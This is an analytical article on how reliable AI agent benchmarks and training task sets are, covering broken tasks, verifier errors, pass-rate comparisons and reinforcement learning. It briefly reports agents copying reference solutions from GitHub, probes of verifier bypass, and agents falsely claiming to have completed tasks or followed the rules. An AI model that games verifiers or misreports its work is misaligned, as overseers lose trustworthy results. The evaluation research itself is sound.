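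Researchers can measure this effect directly in image recognition, because people have twice relabeled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) counts 11.1% of the original labels as wrong. Among the images that one classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong, 28% were mislabeled, and among those that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% were. Only 11% of the images that all 66 got wrong showed a single, correctly labeled object, which is what a builder looking for hard images would want.

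When tasks are chosen because a model failed them, human selection can keep the share of wrong labels from rising. ImageNet-A started from images that ResNet-50 got wrong, and people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. An annotator for Guo's study found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample of ImageNet-A, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

### Two audits of software benchmarks

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only six points in six months, to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the remaining tasks were hard or broken. The audit covered the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

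The auditors found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks they examined (59.4%). That is at least 16% of the full set of 500, since they did not examine the other 362. The flawed tasks had passed an earlier review in which three experts examined every task.

The best model leaves 19% of tasks unsolved and at least 16% of tasks are flawed, but flaws don't necessarily explain nearly all the remaining failures, because models also pass some flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which suggests that the information was in its training data.

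For most of the older benchmarks it examines, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) attributes more than half of model failures to faulty labels. Real failures remained after these were set aside. For example, most of the models got a basic question about what a pronoun refers to wrong.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew this advice less than five months later, after a second audit. An automatic filter first checked the instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task in its own environment and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI based its estimate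 of about 30% on these two figures. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so neither could find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

A company whose models fail a task has some incentive to blame the task. Scale AI, which released the benchmark, had the opposite incentive, but its researchers also found widespread problems. For their corrected version, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), including 89 that they removed. For 223 tasks they changed only grading files, for example to stop a script from running a whole project's tests when only a few counted, so the 480 tasks were not necessarily all broken.

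### Flaws that lower the pass rate and flaws that raise it

OpenAI sorts the defects in SWE-Bench Pro into four types. The examples below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, and OpenAI's two audits.

| Flaw | Example | Effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the instruction never gives that name | Lowers it |
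| Underspecified instruction | The instruction describes one bug, but the tests cover three | Lowers it |
| Misleading instruction | The instruction asks for one space, but a hidden test expects two | Lowers it |
| Low-coverage tests | Users should be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supply one | Raises it |

In the SWE-bench Verified audit, 35.5% of the 138 tasks had overly strict tests and 18.8% had tests for functions that the instruction left out. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's agents found low-coverage tests in only 4.1% of tasks, and its engineers considered such tests the main problem in 9.4%.

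These last figures may be too low because the auditors looked at tasks that agents failed, and agents tend to pass tasks whose tests check too little. The LessWrong post instead examined a random sample of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and identified lenient tests as one of the two most common problems. It also found a task whose tests require the agent to reproduce a bug that the project's developers later fixed.

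*Veritas* (2026) looks for lenient tests by giving official verifiers deliberately corrupted work. The verifiers for six of 66 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks accepted defective output. An audit of failures alone would probably miss such tasks. Correcting only the defects found by that audit would raise the pass rate, even if wrongful passes and wrongful failures had partly canceled out before.

Agents can also raise their score on a sound task by looking up the solution. When Dan and colleagues allowed internet access, one frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

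Terminal tasks can also break because of the software, websites or machines they depend on. Buchanan and colleagues sorted the 28 defective tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 by cause, counting some tasks more than once. In 57%, the instruction did not match what the verifier checked. In 43%, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the machine or its limits caused problems. Changes outside the tasks can make a benchmark harder for an unchanged agent even if nobody edits a task.

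Five tasks account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Their pass rates rose from at most 15% to more than 50% after repair. In such cases, the verifier had often been rejecting agents' valid solutions.

The two weakest of the 19 agents scored lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so these agents usually failed both versions. Fixing defects may therefore hardly change a weak reference agent's score, which makes such an agent a poor choice for detecting them.

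Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, describe the same problem in CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of research papers from their code. They found 15 errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts among its 45 tasks. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to encounter either. The best agent scored 100% on the corrected version.

Audits of other benchmarks have found fewer errors. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 failed attempts to operate websites and desktop programs. They judged 15.3% of the failure verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the attempts the verifier had rejected a good result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from zero of 24 on WorkArena,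 which checks database records, to 21.7% on two of the web benchmarks. These differences are rough because most benchmarks had only 23 or 24 attempts.

### What lay behind 125 unsolved terminal tasks

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of tasks that no agent solves. It uses the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, which include 1,081 submissions, some of them rejected, and the reviewers' discussions. Agents had attempted 639 tasks, at a cost of about $106,000. The released benchmark has only 74 tasks, so the results describe submitted tasks more than released ones.

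The 28,801 recorded trials include several kinds of control:

- 21,219 ordinary attempts by agents
- 4,668 attempts in which the prompt told the agent to pass by any available route
- 1,605 runs of the reference solution
- 1,309 runs of an empty solution, which the verifier should reject

Of the 639 tasks, 125 had no honest pass, meaning that no ordinary attempt succeeded. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues put each of these 125 tasks through the following checks in order and stopped at the first that applied.

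| Check, in order | Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reference solution fail? | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Did infrastructure cause at least half of the ordinary failures? | Limited by infrastructure | 8 |
| Is there firm evidence that an agent can pass by bypassing the verifier? | Passable only by bypass | 4 |
| Did the reference solution pass every recorded run, with at least one run on record? | Certified unsolved | 78 |
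| None of the above | Solvability uncertified | 21 |

The study found a definite problem with 26 of the unsolved tasks (21%) and was inconclusive about another 17%. The remaining 62% may really be difficult.

Two of the tasks have a pass rate of 0%, but the score alone doesn't show how differently the attempts failed. The reference solution to iron-codex passes, but agents failed all 33 attempts, and a typical failed attempt produced about 275,000 tokens of output. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

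The number of certified tasks depends heavily on how much evidence a reader demands:

| Requirements so far | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| No honest pass | 125 |
| The reference solution has passed at least once | 85 |
| Infrastructure caused less than half of the failures | 79 |
| No firm evidence of a verifier bypass | 78 |
| At least two runs of the reference solution | 25 |

The count drops to 25 because the archive has only one run of the reference solution for the other 53 tasks, not because those tasks failed a second test. One run is weak evidence if the result varies between runs. A verifier that wrongly rejects a correct solution one time in five will accept it on a single run 80% of the time, and on two runs in a row 64% of the time.

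The labels seem reasonably stable. Moving the infrastructure threshold to nearby values changed the outcome of one to three tasks, and a deliberate attempt to overturn 12 selected labels overturned none. Individual attempts were harder to classify. A panel of AI judges was unanimous on 48 of 53 disputed attempts, but its majority agreed with the human label on only 41 of the 53.

A larger weakness is that a passing reference solution doesn't show whether the verifier accepts other correct solutions. The most common flaw OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified was a test that accepts the original fix but rejects valid alternatives. A task with that flaw could pass every check in the Terminal-Bench study and be certified as unsolved. The 78 certified tasks may therefore include some for which the verifier rejected a correct solution from an agent. This may also help explain why the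 study found a smaller share of defective tasks than OpenAI did, though the reason may instead be that the Terminal-Bench submissions contained more tasks that were too hard for the agents.

Agents may fail even a sound task for reasons other than its intended difficulty. Some spend most of their time installing software or resolving package conflicts. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues leave a case unresolved when the trajectory doesn't show where the agent got stuck.

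### Rejected submissions and the cost of a success

The same archive shows what a builder would accept by choosing tasks on pass rate alone. Of the 1,081 submissions, 555 closed without acceptance. An AI judge read the review discussions and assigned each of them one main reason, and the study gives the average honest pass rates for several of these:

| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
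|---|---|
| Not difficult enough | 64% |
| Poor quality or metadata | 45% |
| Verifier open to bypass | 41% |
| Broken or inconsistent setup | 18% |
| Ambiguous or underspecified instruction | 17% |
| Verifier tied too closely to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |

Pass rate identifies easy tasks, and insufficient difficulty was the most common reason for rejection. But a rule that accepts tasks with a pass rate below 20% would favor ambiguous and broken ones, because their average pass rates are in the range a builder looks for in hard tasks. Of the 349 rejected submissions that agents had attempted, about 42% had a pass rate of 20% or less. Such a rule also gives task authors an incentive to leave requirements out of the instruction, which is an easier way to lower a pass rate than inventing a harder problem.

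Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also tested whether the effort behind a success indicates a task's difficulty. For each of 346 tasks with at least one honest pass, they recorded the fewest output tokens used in any successful attempt. The median was 24,829 tokens for the 217 tasks that agents seldom passed and 12,388 for the 129 that they passed more often. In a random pair with one task from each group, the seldom-passed task had the higher token count 75% of the time (an AUC of 0.750).

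Part of this difference may come from measuring each task by the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, because that minimum tends to be lower when there are more successes. If successful attempts on every task used between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens, with every value equally likely, the lowest of three would average 20,000 tokens and the lowest of twelve about 13,000, even though the tasks demand the same effort. Using the median token count of successful attempts would avoid this problem.

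Token use also can't help assess the 125 unsolved tasks, because it is measured on successful runs. It is more useful for tasks that agents do pass. If two sound tasks each have a pass rate of 60% but successful runs on one use five times as many tokens, that task probably involves more work.

### Do defects change the ranking?

A defender of pass rates can reply that defects in tasks hurt every agent, so the comparison between agents is still valid. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best support for this. It tested 24 models on 750 tasks, each made from the record of an agent's successful run. The tasks involve calling outside tools, such as databases and web services. A verifier checks whether another agent produces the same required effects, and a model solves a task only if it passes on all three attempts.

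The verifier did not fully pass the original successful runs for 104 of the 750 tasks. The models' pass rate was 11.8% on these flagged tasks and 55.2% on the rest. The flagged tasks were 4.3 times as likely to be unsolved by every model. Overall, 31% of the tasks were unsolved by every model. These figures imply that the flagged tasks made up about 41% of the unsolved tasks, compared with about 14% of the whole set.

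Removing the flagged tasks left the order of the 24 models unchanged. Kamiński and colleagues report that every model gained roughly six points, but the weakest models can't have gained that much. The lowest score was 7.2%, and even if that model had failed every flagged task, removing them would only have raised its score to 8.4%.

If every agent fails the defective tasks, removing them widens the gaps between agents but keeps their order, because it divides every score by the same number, 1 − d, where d is the share of tasks that are defective. The order can change only if some agents pass defective tasks that others fail, perhaps by guessing a hidden requirement or remembering the original solution, or if only some agents can solve the tasks once they are repaired.

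The rankings of Buchanan and colleagues' 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 had a correlation of 0.958, but some agents moved by up to three places. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major problems in 25.7% of them. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the rankings.

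The auditor makes many mistakes, though. On three benchmarks with lists of known defects, 41 to 58% of its findings strictly matched a listed defect. The lists are incomplete, so some of the other findings may be real, but the removed tasks probably included sound ones. Removing sound tasks can change the ranking of agents whose scores are close.

A verifier that is too strict can also fail acceptable results on valid tasks. When people reviewed one model's results on *DynamicMCPBench*, they would have passed 230 of the 461 that the verifier had failed. They rejected only 26 of the 514 it had passed. Kamiński and colleagues note that they checked only one model, so they can't show that the strictness lowers all models' scores equally. A model that often finds unusual solutions might lose more than the others.

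On balance, the evidence supports the reply for broad rankings, but less so for agents with similar scores. The reply doesn't justify relying on a single reference agent's pass rate, because that is an absolute score, and defects mainly distort absolute scores. An agent that solves half of all valid tasks scores 50% on a clean set and 43% on one where 14% of the tasks are impossible. A builder who compares the two sets would conclude that the defective one is harder.

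### What to publish beside a low pass rate

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose that benchmarks report the evidence behind their unsolved tasks. Together with the other audits, their proposal suggests a short list of checks that a builder should publish with a low pass rate:

1. How often the reference solution passed, over several runs on the machines that agents use, and whether an empty solution failed.
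2. How the failed attempts ended. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of them ran out of time, with a range from 18% in the Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code.
3. Whether someone can solve the task from the instruction alone. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, implement each instruction they had repaired after a flag. This can reveal hidden requirements that a run of the reference solution can't.
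4. Whether the verifier rejects incomplete and corrupted solutions, including on tasks that agents pass.
5. Where agents got stuck, and whether that was the part the author meant to be hard.
6. How many tasks remain unresolved, as a separate number, and which version of the task set all the figures describe.

AI auditors can do some of this work. Dan and colleagues examined why strong agents had failed and found 39 suspicious tasks that a comparison of the instructions, tests and reference solutions had missed. But people still have to check the findings. Buchanan and colleagues compared their auditor's flags with the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They found that 57% of the flagged tasks had needed repair, and that the auditor had flagged 71% of all the tasks that needed repair. For SWE-Bench Pro, engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours each.

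A builder who doesn't have time to check every failure can check a random sample. Suppose the reference agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, and a careful review of 30 of the 60 failures finds nine defective tasks. That suggests about 18 defects among all 60. If the 40 passes are sound, the agent's pass rate on valid tasks is then about 40/82, or 49%, with a 95% range of roughly 45 to 53%. At two hours per task, the review would take about 60 hours.

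## Training sets ranked by one agent's pass rate

Builders of training sets rarely publish checks like these, but several compare their tasks with other sets by pass rate. To explain why models learned so much from only 5,723 Terminal-World attempts, Cheng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in the Terminus 2 harness on Terminal-World and three other machine-written task sets. Its pass rate was 39.8% on Terminal-World, 58.1% on Endless Terminals, 59.0% on TermiGen and 79.8% on Nemotron-Terminal. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it was 38.2%.

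They infer that their tasks are much harder than those in the other training sets, and that the recorded attempts therefore contain "higher-quality supervision signals". The pass rates are evidence only of how hard the tasks are. The second claim also assumes that attempts at harder tasks make better training examples, which this comparison doesn't test.

Their own method fits poorly with that assumption. The guidelines that raised the teacher's success rate by 12 points also shortened its successful attempts from an average of 14.3 steps to 12.7. Cheng and colleagues regard the shorter, more direct attempts as better examples, so in this case the examples improved because the tasks became easier for the teacher.

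The Terminal-World paper doesn't state whether the agent had guidelines in the comparison with other sets. The agent probably did, because the 39.8% pass rate in that comparison almost matches the guided rate of 39.6%, and about 40% of the guided attempts in the full training set passed. Without guidelines, Terminal-World would look even harder, with a pass rate of around 28%.

Pan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Task*, interpret a low pass rate more cautiously. They had Qwen3.5-397B write roughly 15,000 tasks while working in real containers, where it could run each solution and its tests. The same model then passed 35.6% of 14,040 attempts at the tasks. Pan and colleagues say only that this pass rate "indirectly reflects" some difficulty.

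An AI judge removed 1,783 of the 5,004 passing attempts, mainly because hints or leaked answers had made the task easier or because the attempt was too short to teach much. The remaining passes make up 23% of all attempts. The leaked answers may have made some tasks look easier than they are.

### Failures that judges considered complete

Cheng and colleagues also report evidence that Terminal-World's verifiers may be too strict. They gave four language models the instruction and full trajectory for each of 300 attempts that the verifier had failed, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Individually, the models judged 63 to 70% of the attempts to be complete. By majority vote, the figure was 67.7%, with a 95% range of 62 to 73%.

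If the same share held for all failures, the pass rate on Terminal-World would be

39.8% + 0.677 × 60.2% = 80.6%.

That is about the same as the 79.8% on Nemotron-Terminal, the easiest set in the comparison. But the correction is probably too large, because judges that work from a transcript can be lenient. The transcript includes the agent's own claim to have finished, which is often wrong. Pan and colleagues examined 146 failed attempts by their trained models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and in 80% of them the agent had marked the task complete although its solution was wrong.

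Cheng and colleagues describe a failure of this kind in their own trained model, which had to fix a document's layout by replacing words with synonyms from a list. The model removed every layout warning, but it used words that weren't on the list and then stated that it had followed the rules. A judge could easily miss such a violation. The four judges agreed fairly well, but they may all have been too lenient. Cheng and colleagues don't report how the judges rated passing attempts or attempts with known errors, which would help show how lenient they were.

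Even if only 32% of the failures were really complete, less than half the share the judges found, the correction would raise the pass rate to 59%, level with TermiGen and Endless Terminals. Those sets might also rise if someone checked their failures in the same way, so the corrected order is still unknown.

Cheng and colleagues use the judges' verdicts to explain why training a model away from failed attempts hurts it. They argue that most of the steps in those attempts are correct. But the more of these attempts actually succeeded, the less the low pass rate reflects difficulty, so they can't rely fully on both the judges' verdicts and the 39.8%.

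### Other agents, other orders

Two other groups have compared some of the same sets. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, present about 6,000 tasks that a language model built by combining published instructions for common computer work. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Terminus 2 on 100 tasks from each of six sets, three times per task. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, ran Gemini-3-Flash-Preview on 250 tasks per set, eight times each, in a harness based on mini-SWE-agent. These are the pass rates on the terminal sets from all three comparisons, leaving out a few that appear only once:

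| Task set | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal | 79.8% | 40.7% | – |
| Endless Terminals | 58.1% | 83.0% | 92% |
| TermiGen | 59.0% | – | 57% |
| Tmax | – | 80.0% | 49% |
| Terminal-World | 39.8% | – | – |
| FACET | – | 27.0% | – |

The first two rows are in opposite order for the two DeepSeek models. Nemotron-Terminal looks 22 points easier than Endless Terminals in the first column and 42 points harder in the second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the stronger model, with 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Shi and colleagues' tests, so its pass rate should be higher on both sets. If its gain in logits had been as large on Nemotron-Terminal as on Endless Terminals, it would have scored about 93% there.

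Random sampling of 100 tasks can't explain this, because the standard error is only about 5 points. The two groups may have drawn from different parts of Nemotron-Terminal. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, the set combines about 230,000 adapted math, programming and bug-fixing prompts, which have no tests, with newly written tasks that do. Its makers released most, but not all, of the new tasks. Ivison and colleagues report finding no released environments for reinforcement learning, while Shi and colleagues list 15,000 runnable tasks.

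Environment failures are another possible explanation. Nemotron-Terminal uses one machine image per subject area instead of one per task, so an image may lack software that a task needs, and there are no reference solutions to reveal this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate rose only from 40.7% to 48.0% with three attempts, so it never solved about half of the tasks. Broken environments would produce that pattern, but so would tasks that were too hard for the agent. The models may also have different strengths, or the groups may have used different settings. Running both models on the same 100 tasks would rule out several of these explanations.

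Endless Terminals and TermiGen also compare differently in the outer columns. They are level for DeepSeek-V3.2, but 35 points apart for Gemini.

There is evidence that Tmax's pass rate depends on the version used. Ivison and colleagues had an AI judge review their original 14,601 tasks, and it rated the verifier too weak in 76.4% of them. They repaired or dropped the faulty tasks and report the 49% pass rate for the remaining 13,565. Shi and colleagues sampled from about 15,000 tasks, probably the earlier release. Their higher pass rate may partly come from verifiers that accepted incomplete work, although they also used a stronger model.

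All three groups found their own set among the hardest. Terminal-World has the lowest pass rate of the training sets in its comparison, FACET has the lowest of six in its comparison, and Tmax has the second lowest of six. The comparisons may still be fair, since builders who aim for a low pass rate will tend to get one. But Terminal-World and FACET aren't in the same comparison, so the table can't show which of them is harder.

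### Many requirements, one verdict

Shi and colleagues attribute FACET's low pass rate to the number of tests each attempt must pass. Its verifiers run 22.8 tests per task on average, compared with 5.5 for Endless Terminals and 3.3 for Tmax, and an attempt passes only if every test succeeds. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted nearly all of the roughly 6,000 tasks once, it passed 89.4% of the individual tests, but only 20.9% of its attempts succeeded.

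An agent that passes each test independently with 89.4% probability would pass 69% of tasks with 3.3 tests but only 8% of tasks with 22.8 tests. FACET's actual pass rate is higher than 8% because errors cluster, with some attempts failing many tests and others none.

The number of tests per task doesn't fully explain the differences in pass rate. Terminal-Lego, another set that Shi and colleagues ran, has 16.6 tests per task and a pass rate of 47.0%, while Nemotron-Terminal has 6.2 tests per task and a lower pass rate.

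On FACET, 54% of failed attempts missed only one or two tests. Often the agent had produced the main file but got one field wrong or left out a secondary file. If a builder allowed up to two missed tests, the pass rate for the same attempts would rise from 21% to about 64%.

There are still good reasons for the stricter rule. Shi and colleagues point out that a single test may cover an essential requirement and that one mistake may fail several tests. A well-formatted financial report is also of little use if its total is wrong. But a pass rate of 21% suggests that the agent was far from solving most tasks, when on FACET it usually came close.

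The order in which Shi and colleagues build a task may also affect how strict it is. A model writes the instruction, writes and runs the reference solution, and then writes the verifier with the resulting files in view. In a trial on 100 common starting points, 46.5% of the tasks built this way worked on the first try, compared with 24.2% when the model wrote the verifier before the solution. The tests match the reference solution better, but they may still reject other correct solutions. Shi and colleagues try to prevent this by testing behavior rather than exact commands.

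A set's pass rate also depends on which candidate tasks its builder manages to get working. Shi and colleagues fed the same 500 pairs of source documents into three construction methods and ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the tasks that survived validation:

| Method | Valid tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified version of FACET | 78 | 80.8% |
| Adaptation of another group's method | 139 | 58.8% |
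| FACET | 350 | 25.1% |

The differences in pass rate may reflect which candidates survived, rather than FACET writing harder tasks from the same material. The simplified method lost 422 of its 500 candidates, and the simplest ideas were probably the most likely to survive. FACET kept many more, 168 of them only after repairs. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the differences in pass rate as descriptive and draw firmer conclusions only about the number of valid tasks.

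### Work and depth

A task can have a low pass rate because it requires a lot of output or because the agent has to keep learning about its surroundings. Huang and colleagues call these two demands work and depth. Work is the number of operations a task requires when the agent already knows the state of the machine. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the output of its last commands before it can choose the next ones. A turn is one reply from the model, which may contain a whole script.

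Ten independent file edits take a fair amount of work but have a depth of one, since a single script can make them all. One of the tasks Huang and colleagues built has more depth. The agent has to pack a program into an archive that someone can unpack in a different location. An ordinary archive unpacks without error, but the program then fails because its files still refer to the old location. An agent that doesn't foresee this has to try the archive, read the result and change its approach.

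In symbols, depth is

D* = min_π max_e n_π(e),

where π is a strategy for choosing commands, e is a possible starting state of the machine, and n is the number of turns the strategy needs. The maximum covers every state that fits the instruction and that the agent can't distinguish in advance. A lucky guess about the software version therefore doesn't make a task shallow.

Nobody can calculate this minimum for a real task, so Huang and colleagues estimate it by limiting turns. An agent first attempts the task twice without a tight limit. If it passes, they try caps of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns, starting with the lowest. In the instruction, they tell the agent the cap and advise it to combine commands, and the harness stops the attempt when the turns run out. The estimated depth is the smallest cap at which either of two models passes.

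The method works only if the models combine commands when they can. To test whether they do, Huang and colleagues wrote tasks with ten steps that an agent could complete with one script, and allowed three turns. The two models they chose, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, passed all 12 attempts. An older model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through the steps one or two at a time and passed none. With that model, the method would have rated tasks as deep when they only required a lot of work.

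These are the medians for the tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved. SETA and RST are two more machine-written sets. Work is the number of lines in the reference solution. Tmax has no reference solutions, so its work is the number of lines in a successful attempt.

| Task set | Solved within 3 turns | Depth | Turns without a cap | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETA | 98% | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Tmax | 100% | 1 | 5 | 58 |
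| RST | 79% | 2 | 7 | 119 |
| FACET | 92% | 2 | 7 | 204 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89% | 1 | 8 | 44 |
| The 105 tasks built for depth | 0% | 40 | 45 | 315 |

In Shi and colleagues' comparison, FACET's pass rate is 53 points lower than Tmax's, but the solved tasks in both sets are shallow and differ mainly in how much work they require. FACET's low pass rate is therefore no reason to expect its successful attempts to teach an agent to investigate an unfamiliar system over many turns. Only the solved tasks matter for training here, because Shi and colleagues took all 1,200 of their training examples from successful attempts.

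Huang and colleagues sampled 210 FACET tasks. The 157 that the agent failed have no depth estimate, and they could be deeper than the ones it solved. Attempts at all 210 averaged only 10 turns, so the failed attempts weren't long on average, but an agent can give up or finish too early on a deep task. The estimate can also be too low for solved tasks, because the models face only one actual starting state and a lucky guess can save them a turn.

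Pass rate and depth can rank two sets in opposite order for the same agent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 25% of the FACET sample in at least one of two attempts, compared with 51% of the 105 tasks that Huang and colleagues built. FACET is harder by pass rate, but the solved tasks in Huang and colleagues' set are far deeper and require more work. They allowed three hours for most of their own tasks and 30 minutes for FACET. The shorter limit probably prevented few passes, because the median FACET attempt took just over three minutes.

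DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did no better on FACET than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although it scores much higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (90.6% by its developer's figures, against the 73.0% that Shi and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-V4-Pro). It solved 25% of its FACET sample in two attempts, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 35% of a different sample in three. Both samples are small, but if ability were the main obstacle, one would expect the stronger agent to do better. Some FACET tasks may contain requirements that even a very capable agent can't infer from the instruction.

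Depth does matter for difficulty within a set. Huang and colleagues compared depth with other models' pass rates on 105 solved tasks from two sets that people wrote or reviewed. Among tasks with similar amounts of work, deeper ones had lower pass rates, with a rank correlation of −0.31. Once depth was known, the number of turns an agent took without a cap didn't improve the prediction. Only tasks with a lot of both work and depth were clearly harder than the rest. FACET has a lot of work and little depth, so this pattern suggests its solved tasks shouldn't be unusually hard. However, the comparison tasks have much shorter solutions, so the pattern may not apply to tasks with 200 lines of work.

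### Labels set in advance

Builders could avoid running an agent if they knew each task's difficulty when they wrote it. Many generation methods ask a language model for an easy, medium or hard task and keep the requested difficulty as its label. Huang and colleagues found that such labels correlate with pass rates far more weakly (−0.07 to −0.11) than human authors' ratings do (−0.46). In the machine-written sets they checked, pass rates fell mainly at the hardest level, which contained few tasks. FACET labels every task "medium", so its labels don't distinguish easier tasks from harder ones.

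The comparison somewhat favors the human ratings, which come from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pass rates on that benchmark are averaged over 15 submissions, while pass rates on the machine-written sets come from only one or two models, and noisier pass rates weaken any correlation. But a label can also be wrong because the model that wrote the task failed to make it as hard as requested.

Human authors seem to notice a task's depth, the number of turns it requires in sequence, which neither solution length nor turn count reveals. Of the 11 sampled Terminal-Bench tasks that their authors rated hard, nine required at least two turns in sequence, compared with eight of the 28 rated easy or medium. Among solved tasks with similar amounts of work, the authors' ratings correlated with depth at 0.55.

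## Pass rate in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning from verified outcomes, the relevant pass rate is the learner's own, which changes during training as the learner starts to pass tasks it used to fail.

### From a group of attempts to an update

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close variant. The learner makes G attempts at a task, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the usual formula for the result, called the advantage:

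Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes the learner more likely to repeat the choices it made in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat those it made in attempts with a negative one.

Each pass has a larger advantage when passes are rarer. If the learner passes one of eight attempts, that pass has an advantage of 2.65. With two passes, each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. With four, each pass has an advantage of 1. But the group as a whole has the most weight when half the attempts pass. The absolute values of its advantages add up to 8.0 with four passes and 5.3 with one.

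The design of the training method partly determines how much rare successes count. Ivison and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation when they train on Tmax, so a group with one pass in eight gets less than half the weight of an evenly split one. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead enlarges the advantage of correct attempts at hard tasks.

If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model and every attempt in every group failed.

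### How often a group is mixed

If the learner passes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, all G attempts pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Learner's pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
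| 40% | 98% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 50% | 99% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | 97% |

A pass rate of 40% seems nearly ideal for reinforcement learning only if it is the pass rate of the model being trained. DeepSeek-V3.2 passes about 40% of Terminal-World, but a small model such as Qwen3-8B may pass only about 1%, as it does on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If so, at most 8% of its groups of eight attempts will contain both passes and failures. The share will be lower if the model's pass rate varies between tasks. For example, if it passes 2% of the tasks half the time and never passes the others, its average pass rate is still 1%, but only about 2% of its groups will be mixed.

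*CoScale-RL* (2026) uses the same formula to argue for more attempts per task when tasks are hard. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but a fixed budget of attempts allows fewer groups. If the learner passes each task 1% of the time, 1,024 attempts produce on average about 10 mixed groups with 8 attempts per group, 9 with 32, or 4 with 256.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) used a toy setting where the learner has to discover that it needs a hammer. The number of groups containing a success was a better predictor of whether learning took off than the number of attempts or problems. Half of all runs took off when about 35 such groups were expected, and nine in ten did when about 80 were. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten with groups of 256. As a compromise, *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes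 giving extra attempts only to the tasks that need them.

### Filtering by the learner's current pass rate

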